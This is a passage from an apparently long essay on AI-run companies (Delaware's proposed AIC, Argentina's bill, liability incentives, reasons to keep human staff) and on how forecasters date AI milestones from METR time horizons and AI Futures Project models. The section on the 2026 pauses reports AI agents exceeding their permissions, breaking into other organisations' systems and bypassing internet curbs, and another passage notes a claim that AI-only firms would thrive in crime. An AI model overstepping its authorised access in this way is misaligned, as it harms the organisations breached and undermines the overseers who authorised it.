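Delaware plans to test a new legal form, the artificial intelligence company, in which an AI agent manages the daily business (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). One person or organisation must own the company and give it enough capital. The owner isn't liable for its debts unless they fail to provide that capital, commit fraud or deliberately break the law. The company must log its activities and tell those it deals with that it is a test. Officials can shut it down, and the programme ends after 30 months. Both writers are promoting the plan. Nay's company leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

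Argentina's government has proposed a similar law. President Javier Milei presents it as creating "non-human corporations", but CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that an "automated company" would need a human administrator. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous form would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations when it is founded. Parliamentary committees were still discussing the bill in late September (Pessarini, 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*).

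The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that AI-run companies would leave no clearly accountable person. Milei replies that a defined legal category would make them easier to regulate. How the law divides the cost of harm also affects whether owners keep human supervisors. Suppose an AI-only firm has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, and a part-time supervisor who costs $30,000 a year would halve that chance. The supervisor would prevent $50,000 of expected damage a year, which is more than the supervisor costs. But if the firm has only $1 million and the owner isn't liable for anything beyond that, the supervisor saves the owner just $5,000. The owner would dismiss the supervisor, and the firm's victims would bear most of the extra risk.

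A rule requiring $10 million in capital would remove this distortion. Delaware's capital requirement may therefore have more effect than the new legal form itself on which firms keep human supervisors. Unlimited personal liability has the opposite effect from a small capital requirement, because an administrator who could lose their house will want to check many of the AI's decisions. Those checks bring back the delay the firm was trying to avoid.

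Copying and merging would make it harder to establish what happened. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law has to identify AI agents and tell them apart to assign responsibility. In Patel's firm, a copy might approve a dangerous product, then merge with the central model and no longer exist as a separate agent by the time somebody sues. The company could still pay damages, but a court would find it hard to decide whether the company's owners had been careless.

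LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime and other antisocial activities, where they have the greatest advantage over human-run firms. If he is right, the first successful AI-only firms may avoid publicity, and we could learn little from them about whether AI could run a hospital or an honest insurer better than people can.

### Customers and undocumented knowledge

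A normal cost comparison leaves out some reasons to keep people. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), from Santander bank's AI lab, propose scoring each job from 0 to 1 on four risks: losing knowledge, becoming less resilient, breaking future regulations and losing trust. They would keep a person involved in any job that scores 0.70 or more on at least one of these risks.

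The score for knowledge that people have never written down, known as tacit knowledge, is

0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × importance

where κ is the extent to which someone could write the knowledge down. In one example, a senior job that needs a lot of expert judgment scores 0.56, so this risk alone wouldn't save it. A branch adviser whom customers expect to be human scores 0.90 on trust, so the AI would assist and the adviser would decide. The weights come from discussions within the lab, and the jobs are stylised examples. They show what a bank's researchers worry about, but not how many customers would leave.

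Better documentation can weaken the case for keeping people. If κ rises from 0.5 to 1, a job's score drops by 0.2, for example from 0.75 to 0.55. In the manual firm, someone could write down the reason for the odd warning on page 3. Newman and colleagues found that developers saw writing down such knowledge for AI tools as one of the more helpful ways to improve reviewing. Doing so may also make those developers easier to replace.

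Regulation may become a stronger reason to keep people. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues assume the regulatory risk score rises by 0.05 a year, so a job that scores 0.62 today would reach 0.77 in three years. A bank that expects regulators to demand human oversight by then may prefer not to dismiss people it would later have to replace.

Customers' preferences are harder to predict. If a fifth of an insurer's customers insist on talking to a person, an AI-only rival can still sell to the rest, and a large enough discount may change the minds of some of that fifth. So these preferences could keep people employed in an industry without preventing AI-only firms from succeeding in it. Delaware's test could provide evidence, because customers would know what kind of company they were dealing with.

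### Trust after the pauses of 2026

Developers sometimes hold back very capable models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September it said it would stop most training of its most capable models, and most use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). These decisions followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permissions, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computer systems.

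OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so its decision is good evidence that how much work a company hands over depends on more than a model's ability at tasks. One could argue that staying within one's authority is also an ability, which GPT-6.1 Astra lacked. An employer would probably agree, since it wouldn't hire a brilliant accountant who broke into other companies' safes. But benchmarks of coding or research don't measure this ability, so a forecast based only on them could predict that firms will remove people sooner than they actually will.

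The delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Developers chose to pause, so the pauses are weak evidence of how cautious ordinary firms would be. They do suggest that an AI-only firm could lose its entire workforce in a day if the developer of its model withdrew it, whereas a human-AI firm could continue slowly with its people. The AI-only firm could reduce this risk by keeping agents from a second developer ready, at some extra cost.

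Owners must also be able to trust the managers inside the firm. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, suggests that owners set duties for AI managers by contract, approve certain decisions themselves, monitor the managers closely and keep the power to remove them. These measures might well reassure investors, but owners who monitor closely enough are again doing operating work.

### Conversion and replacement

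AI-only firms could appear because existing firms gradually remove their people, or because new firms without people take customers from existing firms. The evidence would be different in each case.

| What to watch | Existing firms convert | New firms replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Stay with the same firms | Move to firms that never had staff |
| Jobs | Firms stop hiring and shrink while sales hold up | Firms lose sales, then cut jobs or close |
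| Decisions | People approve nearly everything, then stop reviewing | AI makes them from the start |
| Prices | May stay the same while profits rise | Fall as new firms compete for customers |

Evidence from software suggests that new firms have one advantage. He and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, converting an old firm with undocumented exceptions and outdated systems may be harder than starting a new one with AI.

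However, existing firms already have customers, whereas the agents Bottleneck Labs tested couldn't find any. These firms also have years of private data, and Patel expects such knowledge to become a firm's main protection from competitors once anyone can copy skilled workers.

A rise in the number of new companies would be weak evidence of replacement. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more new apps but no increase in their use, and AI could similarly start thousands of companies that nobody buys from. The number of AI-only firms that still had paying customers after a year or two would be more informative.

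The number of employees can also be misleading. Davis (2026) points out in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and about eight million drivers who are not employees. An AI-run company could hire all its labour this way and report no staff, while people still did most of the work. Governments could prevent some of this by changing who counts as an employee.

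The two routes may also combine. In Cotton-Barratt's scenario, the largest companies are best placed to start new AI-run firms, because they have the most data on good management. The manual firm could set up a subsidiary without staff, give it the archive and send it every new customer. The manual firm's 40 employees would keep serving existing customers until those contracts ended, and nobody would have to decide that AI could do their jobs better.

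## How forecasters estimate the date

If the manual firm's owners knew when AI could do the firm's work without its 40 employees, they could decide when to set up a subsidiary without staff. Most published forecasts don't give that date, because forecasters usually estimate when AI will match people who have no AI, often in a single field such as programming. Their median dates, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, range from 2027 to 2116.

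### What each forecast asks

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research at an AI company during 2027. The AI Futures Project, where Daniel Kokotajlo is executive director, regularly publishes forecasts of several milestones on that path.

Other forecasts come from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. Anyone can make a forecast on the website Metaculus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

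| Milestone | What has to happen | Closest of Cotra's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own thresholds | AI alone produces something (adequacy), more than people alone (parity), or more than people and AI together (supremacy) | |
| Superhuman coder (AI Futures Project, 2025) | AI does any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster, with 30 agents for every engineer | Well beyond parity in coding |
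| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Parity in coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | The company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Somewhat beyond parity in AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Beyond parity in most office work |
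| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | If everyone died, AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves | Adequacy in everything needed to make and run AI |
| General AI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Beyond parity in most office work |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes several set tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | None |
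| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Near supremacy, if the tasks include coordination |

Only Cotra's "supremacy" milestone compares AI with people who also have AI, and she dates it for just two fields, AI research and AI production. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic's researchers could keep up about 62% of their present pace without AI. If so, agents alone would reach parity just above that pace. To count as a Superhuman AI Researcher, agents would have to beat the world's best researchers working without AI, who might manage 75%, for example. To reach supremacy, agents alone would have to work faster than Anthropic's researchers could with agents at that time.

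The choice that defines an Automated Coder is also hypothetical, so two forecasters could watch the same company and disagree about whether it had passed the milestone. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update pointed out that no company faces this choice, and that either option might put one out of business. The project accepted the criticism but said that all the alternatives it had considered seemed worse.

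### From a time horizon to a date

The simplest forecasts extrapolate METR's time-horizon measurements, which come mostly from software tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours.

The doubling time depends on the years included. It was about three months for models since 2024, but between six and seven months for the whole period since 2019. Many forecasters now use about four months. If the pace stays constant, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Going from 16 hours to a work-year of about 2,000 hours is a 125-fold increase, or roughly seven doublings.

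| Horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three work-years | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |
| 125 work-years | 13.9 | 56 months | 98 months |

If the count starts in March 2026, the one-year requirement would be met in July 2028 at the faster pace or April 2030 at the slower one. Requiring three years instead would add six months to the first date and 11 months to the second.

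Forecasters have seriously proposed all three requirements. Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three years until April 2026, when he lowered it to one. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the same project, had a median estimate of 125 years. Both meant the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, which is currently shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Sonnet 3.7's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. A gap of that size would add two doublings, or eight to 14 months, to every row.

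METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. If a model solves most of the longest tasks in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than nearly every task METR has tested. One more success or failure on a long task could then change the estimate a lot.

The forecast date depends more on the time horizon an AI is assumed to need than on errors in measuring current horizons. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours instead of 16, the date would be one doubling earlier, or four months at the faster pace. Requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of one year would make it 28 months later. The AI Futures Project said in August that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

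### What the AI Futures model adds

The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, gave substantial weight to the possibility that each one takes 10% less time than the last. They reasoned that, for people at least, going from one-month to two-month projects seems easier than going from one-day to two-day projects. If the next doubling takes d months, n doublings then take

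d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

With their doubling time of 4.5 months, ten doublings take 29 months instead of 45, and 16 take 37 instead of 72. Any number of doublings takes less than 45 months. Under this assumption, even a horizon of a million years is less than four years away, so the date depends largely on the assumption and hardly at all on the required horizon.

In a second method, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research, and then added time for each ability that AI would still lack. For example, Lifland added three months for AI to handle much larger codebases and six months for it to work from a vague description without ready-made tests. Professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch added 18 months for the latter. Any organisation without people would need this ability, because its customers don't supply tests.

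The current AI Futures Model extends the time-horizon method in four steps.

1. The forecasters choose the level of ability at which they think an Automated Coder would exist.
2. They express that level as effective compute, which is the computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in software. It grows when companies buy more computing or find better algorithms.
3. As AI approaches the level, it does more of the coding. This speeds up research on algorithms, so effective compute grows faster.
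4. After the Automated Coder, the pace depends mostly on how quickly AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. The model uses this to date the Superhuman AI Researcher, TED-AI and superintelligence, which would far surpass the best people.

In his comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, Lifland reported how much some of these choices matter. Raising the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved Kokotajlo's result for the Automated Coder from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years then added 14 months, moving it to December 2029. Constant doublings of 4.5 months would have added 31 months, so the model relies heavily on later doublings being faster. Replacing Kokotajlo's estimate for research taste with Lifland's lengthened the gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

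Because the required horizon is so uncertain, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to choose the level in the first step. Their favourite uses the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, called uplift. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. With a present uplift u and a doubling time d, a 20-fold speed-up arrives after

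d × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift (u) of 2 and a doubling time (d) of 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Present uplift is hard to measure. His rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, gives 44 months with the same doubling time. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, which gives nine months with a doubling time of 3.5 months. If the twelvefold gain that staff reported in October were accurate and applied to coding, less than one doubling would remain.

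The third method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

All three methods gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them without looking at the results first.

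### How the medians moved in 2026

The project's medians moved a lot within a year. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so the last two rows aren't directly comparable with the first two.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
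| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gives four reasons for the April change in his median. The project adopted METR's revised measurements, added results from new models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. He also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that reduction moves the forecast about six months earlier. Perhaps a third of the change in his median therefore came from a new opinion about what an Automated Coder needs, which can't be determined by measuring progress.

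The larger change came in November, after METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimates to calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how independently Claude works gave late 2027. Self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. Among runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, but it was later among runs that also matched a slower pace in May. They all now think this milestone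 will probably arrive in 2027, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

These methods again share much of their evidence, since most rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's data. If the speed-up was 1.3, METR's low figure, and AI caused 80% of it, as METR guesses, then AI's contribution would be a factor of only 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz, so METR's low figure would not have surprised him. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmark scores.

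Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions. They hadn't worked out why their earlier model had been so wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

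Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions. Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The doubling of Anthropic's pace is a good reason to move these dates earlier, but we can't be very confident in a particular year while the report's best evidence is secret.

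The dates also assume that no one deliberately slows AI down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible. Someone who sees a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 on that assumption, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, should put the overall chance at 45%. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

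### Cotra's dates and her debate with Lee

Cotra gave rougher dates for her thresholds earlier in 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year after that. Together, these put parity around 2030 and supremacy around 2031. The last step is short because, at parity, a company would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and they would rapidly improve AI.

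Cotra's statements in November suggest she thinks it could happen sooner. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but this is the result of one simple extrapolation, not her median estimate.

She expects the supply chain behind AI to take longer. In January, in another post on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Such a population would have to mine quartz, manufacture chips, run power plants and repair its own robots, all without people. She doubts that, once AI can do this work, regulation, company culture or physical obstacles would delay its adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies are already automating what they can, and they could take over suppliers that were slow to automate.

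The journalist Timothy B. Lee's estimate is several decades later. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a median of 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this partly on watching how other robots developed. Six years earlier, he had written that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company grew, but they still haven't spread that widely. Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99% of situations ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

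Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough hands, last long enough, or are cheap enough to repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying for most jobs. He expects companies to use specialised machines and have people bring them parts and fix them, so that people do the last 1% of the work for a long time. Cotra thinks poor control software limits robots more than their hardware does. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

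Lee and Cotra agree that growth in robot production is fairly predictable once capable robots exist and production is rising steadily. If companies make 10,000 humanoid robots a year and double production every year, they will make 100 million a year after about 13 years. This fits Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to robots everywhere. Cotra's ten-year date is easier to defend if an AI population needs only a few million robots, which the same growth would provide in about seven years.

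Lee and Cotra also disagree about the importance of knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of workers in Taiwan who know how to set particular machines would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that AI may also become much better at learning from textbooks and trial and error.

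Much of Lee's case doesn't apply to a firm that works on computers. He agrees that an AI could run a whole society through people who wear cameras and follow instructions from earpieces, possibly a decade or more before robots replace those people. The firm that writes manuals needs hardly any physical work. AI could therefore outperform its managers and writers long before Lee's median date, even if he is right about robots.

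### Company targets, panels and surveys

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment. Because OpenAI set this target itself, it also decides what counts as reaching it. Its "research intern" still needed frequent help from people when it was announced, so the "researcher" may need help too. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, within five years. These executives know their unreleased models better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

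Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that general AI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply a 40% chance of general AI by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

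AI Impacts' survey shows that wording can strongly affect the answer. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was whether machines could fully automate every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. Some respondents may have been thinking of tasks that are difficult to separate from a job, but the 69-year gap suggests that many hadn't thought the question through.

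In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, and a weaker version with easier tests in August 2028. None of the stricter tests requires an AI system to win a customer or keep a firm's records accurate for a year.

Members of the AI Futures Project have also given reasons for later dates. The project's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but Brendan Halstead reduced this to 60% in the project's August update. One of his reasons was that AI's honesty and judgment might improve more slowly than its technical ability, which would limit how much of their coding companies can hand over. Lifland added time for a possible shortage of training data and for mistakes in the model.

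Lifland gave much earlier dates in November, but these problems may still exist. The August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. The results cover only tasks with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about how well the model would choose a company's next large project.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

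The main milestones have not been reached, so nobody can yet check how accurate the median forecast dates are. Some steps towards those milestones came sooner than forecasters expected, and others came later.

The scenario in *AI 2027* moved too fast in several respects. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that real progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also counted as a miss the scenario's account of mid-2026, in which China brings its AI projects together and prioritises acquiring computing power. This doesn't refute the authors' forecasts, because 2027 was only the year they considered most likely, and their medians were later. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's dates had been similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

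Other forecasters in 2026 also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Kokotajlo revised his late-2029 median for an Automated Coder after about three months. In the spring, Greenblatt wrote on Redwood Research's blog that he had expected AI progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be quite a bit faster. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

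The forecasters' attempts to learn from their mistakes haven't always helped. In 2025, the project's model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive at the end of 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 because he thought the model might be missing something. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date, and he again moved his dates later than the new model's. Three months later, he moved his median for a still harder milestone to 2027. His caution may still prove right, since METR's estimate is uncertain and the milestone hasn't been reached.

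Large changes in a median don't necessarily mean that a forecaster was careless. In April 2025, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive between 2026 and some time after 2050, a range that includes all his later medians. Anyone who treated 2030 as a fixed date would have ignored most of his forecast. The width of the range is more useful to the manual firm's owners than the median, because they might have to manage a sudden change within two years or keep training new writers for another 20.

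### Disagreements about ability, adoption and definitions

Forecasters disagree partly about what AI will be able to do, including whether time horizons will start doubling faster, how fast research taste will improve, and whether Anthropic's progress has really doubled. New measurements could settle much of this. If METR tested AI on longer tasks and found that horizons still doubled every four months up to several hundred hours, a seven-month doubling time would be much harder to defend.

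Lee and Cotra also disagree about the abilities of robots' hands and software, but their dispute about repairs and production is mainly about adoption. Both would watch similar evidence, including how many humanoid robots companies make, how much the robots cost, and how many human jobs remain in chip factories. If robotics advanced rapidly but there were still few humanoid robots, Lee would take that as a sign that people would stay essential. Cotra would give this less weight if specialised machines were still taking over more of the work.

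Other differences in the dates come mostly from definitions. TED-AI has to handle virtually all cognitive tasks, while AI Impacts' question also includes physical ones, so the first could arrive decades before the second without either forecast being wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland's requirements of one year and 125 years differ partly because they count work differently when many people do it in parallel. If 50 programmers spend a year on a program together, the project can be counted as one year of work or as 50. That choice alone changes the requirement by more than five doublings, or about 22 months if each doubling takes four months.

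Suppose TED-AI arrives at the end of 2027, as the AI Futures Project now thinks quite possible, and firms adopt it as fast as Cotra expects AI companies to. By 2030 an AI-only rival could do all the manual firm's office work at least as well as a top expert. The manual firm could use the same AI and keep its three most useful people to meet customers and decide what to sell. Which firm did better would depend on whether those three people added enough value to outweigh their pay and the delays they caused, and none of these forecasts estimates that.
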